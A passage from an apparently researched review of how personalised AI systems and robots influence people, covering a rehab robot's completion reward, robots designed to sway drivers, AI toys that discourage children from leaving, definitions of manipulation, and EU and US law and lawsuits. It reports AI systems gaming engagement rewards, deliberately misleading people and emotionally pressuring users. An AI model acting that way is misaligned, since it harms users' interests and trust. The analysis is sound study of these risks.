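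The researchers had 33 clinicians act as patients with different abilities, to avoid testing an untrained policy on real patients. They used 63 recorded sessions to build a simulated patient, and trained and tested the policy only in simulation. The policy adjusted to good and bad days within a few sets, but on bad days it still requested an average of up to 1.1 repetitions more than the simulated patient could manage. Effort on those days averaged between 3.7 and 4.7, compared with a target of 3.

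A simpler reward of 1 point for each completed exercise could harm patients even if the robot never asked too much of them. Suppose a patient completes an easy exercise 95% of the time and gets 1 unit of benefit from it, and completes a hard one 70% of the time and gets 3 units. The hard exercise has the higher expected benefit, 2.1 units compared with 0.95, but the robot earns more points by always choosing the easy one.

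Now suppose each easy session makes her less willing to try the hard exercise, lowering her chance of completing it by 3 percentage points.

| Easy sessions so far | Chance of completing the hard exercise | Expected benefit of the hard exercise | Expected benefit of the easy exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 2.10 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 55% | 1.65 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 31% | 0.93 | 0.95 |

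After 13 sessions, the easy exercise is now expected to help her more in her next session than the hard one. A therapist who assessed her only then would conclude that the robot had chosen well, although its earlier choices had made the hard exercise less useful to her.

The robot would choose the easy exercise even if she stayed just as willing to try the hard one, so it has no incentive to lower her willingness. This isn't user tampering by Evans and Kasirzadeh's test. Planning further ahead wouldn't make the robot protect her willingness, because the easy exercise earns 0.95 points a session however willing she is.

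Real patients might respond the opposite way. Ross and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are most motivated by tasks that challenge them to the right degree, and for some patients that may mean starting with easy exercises. If each easy session instead raised the patient's chance of completing the hard exercise by 3 percentage points, that chance would reach 97% after nine sessions, and the completion reward would then favour the hard exercise. The robot could discover this only by offering the hard exercise again. An exploration bonus like Lindsey's would make it do so occasionally, but if the patient had become less willing to do the hard exercise, the robot would return to the easy one immediately because of the completion reward.

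## What a robot's physical presence adds to its influence

An exercise robot rewarded for completed exercises has much the same incentive as a feed rewarded for clicks. Its power over people may differ, though, and most evidence on influence comes from screen-based systems. A robot can move towards someone, hand them things or stand in their way, and people tend to assume it does so intentionally. But it also interacts with far fewer people than a feed does, so it has less opportunity to learn what influences them.

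### What a body changes

Andriella and colleagues give three reasons to expect a personalised robot to have more influence than software on a screen. First, it acts in the person's own space, so it can change what she does as well as what she knows. If a care robot fetches her things before she asks, she has fewer reasons to get up. Second, it can approach the relatives and visitors who share that space and draw out information that a fixed sensor would only pick up by chance. Third, it often acts in a role such as tutor, therapist or carer, and people expect anyone in such a role to be competent and to care about them. They may therefore take a robot therapist's suggestion as professional advice when an algorithm chose it to keep them engaged. Andriella and colleagues conclude that people scrutinise a robot least in the roles where it has the most influence.

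Andriella and colleagues acknowledge that on-screen tutors have roles too, so they claim only that a body strengthens the effect. They also argue that a body makes personalised behaviour more noticeable and therefore harder to ignore. But being noticeable could also protect people, who can see a robot blocking the door but can't see which videos a feed left out. This protection is limited, because a patient who sees a robot choose an easy exercise still doesn't know that the robot earns a reward when she finishes.

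### Physical robots compared with screens

The embodiment hypothesis is the idea that a physical body measurably affects social interactions. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviewed 65 studies published between 2003 and 2017. According to Andriella and colleagues' summary of the review, people perceive physical agents more favourably than virtual ones. A body can also improve how well people do a task, particularly when the robot acts as their superior or subordinate.

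Studies of people's behaviour are more informative about a robot's influence than studies of their opinions of it. Andriella and colleagues cite an experiment by Leyzberg and co-authors in which people learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from personalised tutoring by voice alone or on a screen. They also cite healthcare research in which people followed instructions from a robot more than instructions from a tablet. However, a robot differs from a tablet in being a character as well as having a body, so physical presence alone may not explain that result.

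Pei and co-authors compared a physical robot, a virtual robot and a map in an experiment. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on machines that apologise, reports that people trusted both robots more than the map and were less stressed when using them. Pei and co-authors reported no direct difference between the two robots. People may have been responding to the robot's character, which a screen can also provide.

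Studies have found conflicting results on whether people trust a physical robot more than other artificial agents. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises an experiment in which people discussed their health habits with either a physical robot or a software agent. They interacted much more with the robot and rated it more trustworthy and competent. But van Maris and co-authors found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, and Kontogiorgos and co-authors found none between a robot and a smart speaker.

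Both null results have complications. People in the van Maris study trusted the robot more in later sessions, which Andriella and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of persuasion, although familiarity could also explain it. In the Kontogiorgos study, people were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker after mistakes, so a questionnaire about trust can miss a difference in behaviour.

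People can also become more suspicious of a robot when they attribute intentions to it. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a person or a robot offered people either a cookie or a cookie and two dollars. The extra money made the offer less attractive because people inferred a catch, and this effect was larger when the person or robot was physically present. People were more likely to accept an offer from a human in the room than from one on a screen, but they were no more likely to accept a robot's offer when it was in the room.

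These studies suggest that a body often makes people like a robot more and spend more time with it, and sometimes makes them more likely to learn from it or do what it asks. The evidence that a body makes people trust a robot more is weak. *AI Apology* notes that most of the studies of physical robots it covers showed people only a virtual version, a video or a written description, which may have hidden the effects of a body.

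Even less is known about robots that use language models. According to *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), such robots hold people's interest better than voice or text alone, but no earlier research had measured whether people change their decisions to follow a robot's suggestions.

### Fewer users and less data

Suppose half the visitors to a museum accept when a robot offers them a tour, and engineers want to know whether a new wording would raise the acceptance rate to 51%. By the usual statistical standards, they would need to try each wording on about 39,000 people. A large platform could reach that many users in minutes, but a robot that meets 20 people a day would need more than ten years to test both wordings. Detecting a rise to 60% would take only about 390 people per wording, and the robot could finish in under six weeks.

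A robot that learns alone has few encounters to learn from, so it can find only tactics with large effects, which people are more likely to notice. The shopping-mall robot described earlier, for example, had only about 480 encounters in which to learn from each of its rewards. But many robots don't have to learn alone. A manufacturer can combine records from every robot it has sold, and a robot that runs on a language model starts with what the model learned in training. A robot in someone's home also observes the same person for months, in more detail than a feed could, so it may learn a lot about that person even if it knows little about anyone else.

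### Robots designed to influence people

Some engineers deliberately build robots to influence people, often for ordinary reasons. For example, a self-driving car that never edged into a busy lane might wait forever for a gap. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, define a robot's policy as influential if it earns more reward on average than the robot's original policy and the person responds by following a different policy from her usual one.

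This definition resembles Evans and Kasirzadeh's account of user tampering, but it concerns what people do rather than what they think. It also applies whether or not the person benefits. A car that gets a speeding driver to slow down meets the definition, and so does one that pressures a careful driver into giving way.

An earlier study, *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), tested a common method on 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Participants earned points for getting further along the road. The self-driving car's reward fell as they drove faster, so it gained by lowering their scores. It planned each encounter as a game in which it moved first and the driver then did whatever was best for her own score. Each person met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout.

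At first, many drivers gave way. By the end, the online participants passed the car more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely given way before. Drivers in the simulator got further in their last encounter than in their first on all three kinds of road. They had already practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so better driving probably doesn't explain the change. They had learned what the car would do and how to get round it.

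### Modelling how people adapt

The car lost its influence because its model of the driver never changed. Sagheb and colleagues' 2025 method adds two hidden quantities to the model. The first, z, is the driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively or aggressively. The second, φ, is the rule by which she changes strategy, such as "slow down if the car cuts in". If s is the visible state of the road, the model has three parts:

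driver's action = π(s, z)

next z = g(s, car's action, driver's action, z, φ)

next φ = h(s, car's action, driver's action, φ)

Older methods leave out the third part, so they assume that a driver who slowed down for the car yesterday will slow down for it next month. In the new method, cutting in today may also change φ, and the driver may start to accelerate when she sees the car coming. The car can't observe z or φ, so it keeps a range of possible values, updates their probabilities after each of the driver's actions, and chooses actions that maximise its total expected reward across all encounters.

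Suppose a self-driving car repeatedly meets the same driver, who gives way 90% of the time at first. Each time the car cuts in, her chance of giving way next time falls by 10 percentage points. Each time it holds back, the chance rises by 10 points, up to 90%. The car scores 1 if it cuts in and she gives way, −1 if it cuts in and she doesn't, and 0 if it holds back. If the car's model assumed that her behaviour never changed, it would predict a total score of 8 from cutting in at ten encounters, but the average total would be −1. Cutting in at every other encounter would give an average total of 4. Modelling how she adapts would therefore lead the car to use its influence sparingly.

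Finding the best plan in such a model can take too much computing, so Sagheb and colleagues tested a simpler version on a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone crossed their path. Each person had 25 encounters with a drone that used the older method and 25 with one that earned extra reward for keeping people unsure of its goals. In practice, the second drone switched at random between backing away early and backing away only when someone came very close. It spent significantly less time backing away, which the researchers took as a sign that people were giving way to it.

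This evidence is fairly weak because the two drones also followed different rules about when to back away, which could have affected how long they spent in reverse even if people walked no differently. The design is still notable because engineers usually want a robot to make its intentions clear, while the 2022 paper proposes that robots may "mislead humans" to keep their influence.

The full method got a better test in a driving simulator. Twenty people each had 60 encounters with each of three cars, half on a highway and half at an intersection. One car used the older method, another used the same method with random variation in its movements, and the third used the full model of how drivers adapt. All three slowed people down at first. By the end, drivers had learned to work around the first two, but the third still slowed them on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection.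 It also had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, though on the highway it had about as many as the car with random movements. Participants found the third car harder to predict and said they changed their driving more because of it.

The 2022 study gives some reason to expect that people will see through manipulative robots, since the influence faded after a dozen encounters on each kind of road. The later study shows that engineers can prevent this, at least in a simulator. But the successful car needed a lot of help, which is some reason to doubt that robots will gain ever more control over people. The researchers gave it a reward for slowing people down, a simple road and a model of how drivers adapt. Making its movements random was not enough.

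Drivers could also see their score, so they knew at once how much giving way had lowered it. The owner of a companion robot that keeps her talking all evening sees no such score, so she may adapt more slowly or never. Her trust in the robot might even grow, as the van Maris study suggests. The drone and driving studies also had few participants, mostly young men from one university, and each dealt with one robot at a time. The studies measured how people moved and drove, so they provide little evidence about whether a robot could change what people want.

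### Manipulation by design and by accident

The simulated car was explicitly rewarded for slowing drivers, but Andriella and colleagues argue that robots can also manipulate people, steering them against their considered interests, when nobody intends it.

On one account, intentional manipulation begins at the design stage, when a company builds a goal such as maximum engagement or compliance into a robot. Unintentional manipulation develops later, through repeated interaction. For example, a rehabilitation robot could record a patient's cheerfulness after easy exercises as a preference for them. If her good mood continued, it would reinforce that record, and the robot could come to favour easy exercises and hold back her recovery without anyone having decided that it should.

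Intentional and unintentional manipulation can be hard to tell apart. An engineer who chooses engagement as a reward may sincerely believe that it measures enjoyment. Andriella and colleagues would count the choice of goal as a source of intentional manipulation, but they also say that such goals can favour influence only implicitly. It may be more useful to ask what the engineer knew about the goal's effects and whether anyone checked them.

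It is difficult to check whether a robot manipulates its users because companies and researchers often judge it by the same metrics it maximises. Andriella and colleagues think that for most of the risks they discuss, such as a loss of independence, a robot's own metrics merely miss the harm. With manipulation, they argue, the "metrics may constitute the risk". If a companion robot keeps a woman talking by seeming hurt whenever she tries to end a conversation, the company records the extra time as an improvement, and engineers may strengthen the behaviour that produced it.

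Engagement can also rise when a robot is helping, so Andriella and colleagues go too far when they describe such an evaluation as aligned against the user's interest. Children with a personalised Tega robot learned more words, and engagement was half of that robot's reward. Detecting influence doesn't prove manipulation either, since a patient may want a robot to push her to exercise. Researchers have to compare the influence with the person's own goals.

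This account draws on earlier literature and workshop debates among 16 experts, and it includes no new experiment showing that a robot became manipulative in this way. Andriella and colleagues suspect that their field is biased towards studying benefits over risks, which may partly explain why such experiments are scarce.

### Companion robots and toys that discourage goodbyes

People can become strongly attached to robots. Andriella and colleagues cite an older care home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal designed for people with dementia. Deng and colleagues warn that taking away a robot may cause grief and anxiety. But people also become attached to ordinary stuffed animals, so attachment doesn't show that a robot has learned to encourage it.

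Consumer groups have found more direct attempts to hold children's attention. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, by Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, describes tests of four toys with built-in chatbots: a teddy bear called Kumma, Grok, and the robots Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Companies market such toys for children aged 3 to 12. When testers said they had to go, two of the four toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

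According to a letter from two senators to Miko's maker (U.S. Senate (2026)), PIRG found that the robot sometimes expressed disappointment when a user had to leave, including by shaking. The company had told the senators that its robots recognise commands to stop, which may be true even if a robot shows disappointment first. But the letter also cites PIRG's finding that parents could set time limits on a companion phone app but not on the robot itself, and that the parental controls gave misleading information about how much a child was using it.

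Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews children's media, tested the AI toys Miko 3, Bondu (a stuffed dinosaur) and Grem (a plush alien). It concluded that AI toys create emotional attachment "by design" and that some exploit it to sell subscriptions. In its survey of parents, 22% wanted such toys to be companions for their children and 56% explicitly did not. WCBM's *AI-enabled toy warning from Common Sense Media* quotes Torney, a member of the group's staff, as saying that toys claimed to be real, to love the child and to be at least as important as friends. A separate finding, that 27% of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children, mostly concerns problems other than attachment. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) lists self-harm, drugs, unsafe role play and inappropriate boundaries among the problems.

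Some toy makers have responded to criticism. After PIRG's findings, Curio, which makes Grok and Grem, said it was working to address any concerns, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. Kumma's maker changed the bear after an internal safety audit, as The National (2025) reported, though the main complaints about Kumma concerned sexual topics and advice on lighting matches.

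The tests covered only a few toys, the testers were adults, and both groups campaign on children's safety. The testers recorded what the toys said and did, not how children reacted, so there is no equivalent to the companion-app experiments that timed how long adults stayed after a manipulative farewell. A shaking robot might keep a child playing longer than a message on a screen would, or it might frighten her into leaving.

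### Scripted and learned behaviour

When a toy pleads with a child to stay, the behaviour could have at least four origins, each of which would leave different evidence. The toy may never have learned that pleading gets children to stay.

| Origin of the plea | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The maker wrote the line or programmed the movement | It appears in the toy's code or in its instructions to the language model |
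| The language model produced it because of its general training | The same model pleads in other products without instructions to do so |
| The maker compared several versions and kept the one that held children longest | The company has records of the tests, and every toy changes after an update |
| The toy learned it from one child's reactions | It pleads more often with children who stay when it does, and less with others |

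The first two explanations seem the most likely for many current toys, because a small company can make one without training a model. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes a March 2026 PIRG report that found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models. PIRG's researchers also built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes each. Miko robots used Google's Gemini, although Google's terms prohibit its use in products for under-18s. A toy maker may have failed to remove clingy behaviour that came with a general-purpose model. The maker is more likely to have programmed a shaking movement itself, even if a language model controls when it happens.

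Toys could also learn from engagement. Miko's privacy policy allows the company to collect data on users' "emotional states", and the senators asked what this data was and how the company used it. They also found that the robot communicates with the company's servers very often. The company could use such data to reward a learning system, but collecting the data doesn't show that it does so. The consumer tests provide no evidence that any of these toys learned to plead because pleading kept children playing.

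A scripted plea can do as much harm as a learned one, and it is better evidence of intent because someone at the company chose it. It is also easier to remove. If engineers delete one phrase from a toy that has learned to plead, the toy might learn another with the same effect, much as the booking chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips when it could no longer lie to them. To test whether a toy learns from an individual child, a tester could compare a new toy with one of the same model that has spent several weeks with a child who tends to stay when asked. If the used toy pleads more often, and resetting its memory removes the difference, it probably learned to plead more from that child.

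## When influence counts as manipulation, in theory and in law

Most people would call it manipulation when a toy pleads with a child to stay, but a feed that slowly narrows someone's tastes is harder to judge. Every system that personalises influences its users, and a tutor or coaching robot that didn't would be useless. Anyone who calls some of this influence manipulation therefore has to explain how it differs from the rest. Philosophers disagree about that difference even for manipulation between people. Legislators and courts have still had to adopt tests for manipulation, and those tests differ.

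### Four tests applied to one feed

Carroll and colleagues (2023) sort definitions of manipulation by which of four things they require: an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, covertness, and harm. One test case is the feed that planned ten steps ahead and learned to show its user only narrow items, because she came to like them more with each one she saw.

This feed had an incentive, because changing her tastes raised its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues say an incentive isn't enough for manipulation. It isn't necessary either, because an untrained system could in principle manipulate somebody by chance. But they expect incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. The concept of an incentive is therefore more useful to an engineer trying to prevent manipulation than to a judge deciding whether it took place.

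Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. A user probably knows that software picks her items and that the company wants clicks, but she doesn't know that each narrow item makes the next one more attractive. It is unclear which kind of ignorance should count. Asking users what they know is unreliable because survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Carroll and colleagues call influence that a person knows about persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't.

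Some researchers define manipulation mainly by its covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns people about chatbots' manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. This definition fits a chatbot that secretly promotes a product, but it fits the companion apps less well, because users could see that the app was pleading with them to stay. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a rough guide but warns against tying manipulation to it too closely. One common philosophical account describes manipulation as pressure, which needn't be hidden.

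Under one proposed standard, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying this standard to the feed requires knowing what she would have watched without it, and how she would have changed. Comparing her with her old self would count every change as harm, including becoming better informed. Some researchers instead estimate how her tastes would have shifted without the recommender. Someone still has to decide whether the difference is bad, and the answer may depend on whether the narrow items are opera recordings or conspiracy videos. Harmless influence can also look manipulative. For example, making organ donation the default raises registrations mostly through inertia, without giving anyone a reason to donate.

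The same change in tastes can come about in several ways, and the four tests then give different answers.

| How her tastes narrowed | Incentive to change her | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feed plans ten steps ahead | Yes | Depends on the definition | Yes | Depends on the items |
| The feed shows the best match each time, and her tastes drift | No | No | Yes | Depends on the items |
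| Engineers keep whichever version wins a long test | Yes, hidden in the selection | Perhaps the company's, not the feed's | Yes | Depends on the items |
| She asks the feed to teach her to enjoy opera | Yes | Depends on the definition | No | Probably none |

A definition based only on harm puts the planning feed and the drifting feed in the same category, because both leave the user in the same place. A definition that requires intent could count only the planning feed as manipulation. Covertness is the only criterion that clearly separates the opera lessons from the other cases.

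### What intent can mean for a learned policy

Carroll and colleagues propose that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that its designers remain responsible for it. Even this definition is hard to apply to a policy learned by Q-learning, because the policy may be only a table of estimated values and any planning took place during training.

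Researchers have tried to define intent precisely, and whether the feed meets the definition depends on which one we use. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a system intends an action, roughly, if it had alternatives and its own model predicted that none of them would serve its goals better. The feed's model predicted more total clicks from starting with a narrow item than with a broad one, so the feed intended to show the narrow item, but that doesn't yet mean it intended to change her.

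Ashton's definition of intent borrows from criminal law and covers results as well as actions. A system intends a result only if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The feed can observe a user's clicks but not her tastes, so by this standard it may have intended the extra clicks but not the change in her tastes that produced them.

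Kenton and co-authors define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Carroll and colleagues think this definition could help measure intent. The resulting test closely resembles Evans and Kasirzadeh's test for user tampering, and the feed passes both for the same reason. The practical advantage is that nobody has to find a model of the user inside the system. But a feed that has stopped learning no longer adapts, so the result applies to the feed together with its training, which the company controls.

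The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of intending to, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about the means. Her account of human manipulators may fit the company behind a feed better than any of the earlier definitions fits the feed itself. A company that rewards clicks and never checks how its feed gets them comes close to Baron's description.

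Dropping intent altogether also creates a problem. A feed that is still trying items at random might once do something covert and harmful that happens to increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that called this manipulation would be too broad, because the system did it by accident.

### Whose preferences should judge the change

The harm test requires us to know what is good for the user, but her own view of that has changed. She might have objected to the narrow items beforehand but be glad of them now. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and so asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

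Suppose the assistant can either support Alice's diet for ten weeks or soothe her worries and order fast food. At first Alice is health-minded and scores a week of healthy meals at 5 and a week of fast food at −5. If the assistant soothes her, she becomes carefree after the first week and scores them at 2 and 10 instead. The better choice therefore depends on whether we use her health-minded scores or her carefree ones.

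| Whose preferences count | Support her diet | Soothe her worries |
|---|---|---|
| Alice as she was at the start | 50 | −50 |
| Alice as she is each week | 50 | 85 |
| Alice as she ends up | 50 | 100 |

Alice is sick and asks an assistant for help. If the assistant is judged by her preferences after it has influenced her, it has a reason to talk her out of caring about her health. She would end up satisfied, but that outcome would have horrified her when she asked for help.

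Her original preferences seem to be the right guide only until her doctor tells her that she has recovered and can eat what she likes. An assistant that served only those preferences would keep refusing her, and would have an incentive to revive her worries if that kept her on the diet. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Original preferences can even be a reason to change a person. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he turns out to hate, and keeps him there because his earlier self would have approved.

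Asking what Alice would want on reflection, when she is calm and well informed, doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as reflection. If designers assume that she would choose health, the assistant will overrule her even when she has weighed the risk and prefers the pleasure. If they ask her to reflect after months of reassurance, she may endorse the reassurance. Defining manipulation as influence against a person's considered interests has the same weakness, because a system can influence what that person considers.

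Carroll and colleagues also examine a more cautious standard, under which influence is "unambiguously desirable" only if every version of the person who could result likes it at least as much as having no system. Suppose Alice would eat healthily half the time without an assistant. Over ten weeks, health-minded Alice would score that at 0 and carefree Alice at 60. An assistant that supports her diet fails the standard because carefree Alice scores it at only 20, and one that soothes her fails because health-minded Alice scores it at −50. The only acceptable assistant is one that does nothing, even though Alice asked for help.

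Some influence would not count as manipulation. A system that picks a student's maths exercises is supposed to change what she believes, and she may prefer the lessons to none both before and after learning the material. Therapy is less straightforward. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot built around his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, but good therapy might change his mind in a way he would have rejected at the start.

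He can agree to the process at the start. This suggests judging influence partly by whether the person asked for it, not only by whether an earlier or later self likes the result. The 2023 paper proposes that platforms ask people how much time they would want to spend on the service next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. A feed that narrowed someone's tastes without asking would fail the first half of that test even if she was happy with the result. Platforms have a conflict of interest, since many users might ask to spend less time on the service. Still, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without solving the underlying problem.

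### European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if they meet certain conditions. The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

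The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but "or the effect" seems to remove that requirement. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which discusses an earlier draft, suggests interpreting "purposefully" through incentives, intent and covertness, so that the ban would cover systematic behaviour but not accidents. It also argues that a system can have intent in this sense without reasoning as a human does. According to the final Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, a company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission goes further in its non-binding 2025 guidelines, saying that the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody wanted it to learn them.

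A company therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody designed the manipulation. It is harder to prove that the system distorted a decision and that significant harm followed. A feed that narrows someone's taste in music probably does no significant harm, and a gradual change of taste involves no single decision that a court could examine. The case would be stronger against a feed that led a depressed teenager towards videos about self-harm. Even then, a regulator would need evidence of what the teenager would have done otherwise, which usually requires a comparison group.

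Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a hidden or deceptive technique. According to the recitals, the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards and has the patient's explicit consent.

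The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms and requires less proof, since neither intent nor harm is necessary. Article 25 forbids platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. This rule is better suited to a hard-to-find cancel button than to a ranking that influences someone's tastes over months. It also excludes practices that EU consumer and data protection law already covers.

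The DSA's rules on systemic risk fit the problem of the narrowing feed better. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including serious harm to mental well-being, and to consider how their recommenders contribute. These rules can cover small changes across many people because nobody needs to identify a victim or a distorted decision. But they are less strict, since platforms don't have to eliminate the risks. Article 38 also requires platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling.

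### California's law on feeds for minors

SB 976, which California passed in 2024, uses none of the four tests and requires no proof that a feed addicted, deceived or harmed anyone. It restricts what it calls addictive feeds, which it defines as those that select or rank other users' posts using information about the viewer or her device, with exceptions such as search results and posts from accounts she has chosen to follow. Companies may not show an addictive feed to a minor without a parent's consent, and from 2027 they must make a reasonable effort to establish who is a minor.

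That makes the law easier to apply than Article 5, but its scope is a poor match for manipulation. It restricts a harmless personalised feed of knitting videos but not a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager, because the chatbot doesn't show her other users' posts.

In August 2026 a federal judge rejected a request by Google, TikTok and Meta to block SB 976. The companies argued that the law violates the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge saw personalised feeds for minors as a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than the companies' speech. The metaphor helps the state's case, but it assumes that feeds don't change those interests. If a feed narrows its user's tastes, it partly reflects its own earlier recommendations. That might make the feed look more like the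 company's expression, but it would also strengthen the case for regulating it.

After the ruling, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed a further attempt to stop enforcement, citing the state's interest in children's health, according to MediaPost's *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the law on behalf of teenagers instead of the companies. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) sets out its argument that the state can't stop young people from receiving recommendations of what others have posted.

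### The addictive-design cases

American courts have considered whether companies are liable for designs that hook young people. In the first such case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent on 25 March 2026 and awarded a young woman $6 million (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Negligence means carelessness that causes injury, so her lawyers did not have to prove that anyone intended to harm her.

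As of December 2026, the verdict stands but isn't final. The trial judge refused to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

No second Los Angeles jury has yet ruled on the theory. Two more teenagers, who blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use, were due to go to trial in the autumn. They had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, and Meta settled with both in October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled in early November during jury selection, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media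 Harm Trial* reported. Thousands of similar lawsuits remain.

Meta also lost in New Mexico, where a jury reached a $375 million verdict the day before the Los Angeles one, finding that the company had hidden the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention. Moon (2026), in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, reports that the judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably harms the public.

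The state had also asked for changes to Meta's recommender, but the judge did not order any, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). The reasons included the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court may therefore find it easier to make a company pay for the effects of its ranking than to make it change the ranking. Meta said it would appeal.

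In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger penalty, $25 billion, over what Facebook had told people about privacy and content moderation (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). This ruling was not about addiction. Meta plans to appeal it too.

The biggest changes to Meta's products have come from a settlement. In August the company agreed with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories to pay up to about $17 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, quotes a campaigner who welcomed the settlement's time limits, warnings and age checks for young users. Other observers objected that some terms would not have survived a constitutional challenge if a law or court had imposed them.

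### Whether the science supports the verdicts

The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people, and some critics say the science of addiction is too weak to support such verdicts. The DSM, American psychiatrists' main diagnostic manual, lists gambling disorder but no disorder of social media use. Average effects also look small. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Even that correlation could be partly due to unhappy teenagers spending more time online.

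Some fierce critics of Meta are uneasy about the verdicts for other reasons. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns people who welcomed the verdicts to think about what they were cheering for. A common worry is that penalising infinite scroll amounts to penalising speech, because people keep scrolling only for the content.

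The scientific objection is weaker against the Los Angeles verdict than it first appears. A negligence case concerns one person's injury, which doesn't have to match a diagnosis in a manual, and a small average effect can hide a few people who suffer badly. Experimental evidence also suggests that people use these products more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid people to cut down on social media for a while, and participants kept using it less after the payments stopped. They also used it less when they could set their own limits. *Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This supports the idea of an impulsive self at odds with a reflective one, although wanting to use an app less is far from being ill.

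The critics have a stronger case on causation. No court can find out how one girl would have fared without Instagram, so a jury has to infer it from her history and from experts who disagree. The critics' objection also has more force in New Mexico, where the judge called Meta's platforms a "significant contributing factor" in a mental health crisis among the state's young people. Small average effects count directly against that claim because it is about a population.

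These cases also provide little evidence about whether algorithms learn to change what people want. Engineers deliberately chose autoplay and infinite scroll, which can hold a viewer's attention even if the system has no model of that viewer. A jury can reasonably find such a design careless without deciding whether the ranking algorithm manipulated anyone.

### Which rules would reach a robot

Legislators wrote most of the rules on feeds for platforms, so a robot that never shows users' posts would usually fall outside them.

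| Rule | Does it require intent? | Does it require harm? | Could it reach a robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No, a distorting effect can be enough | Yes, significant and at least reasonably likely | Yes |
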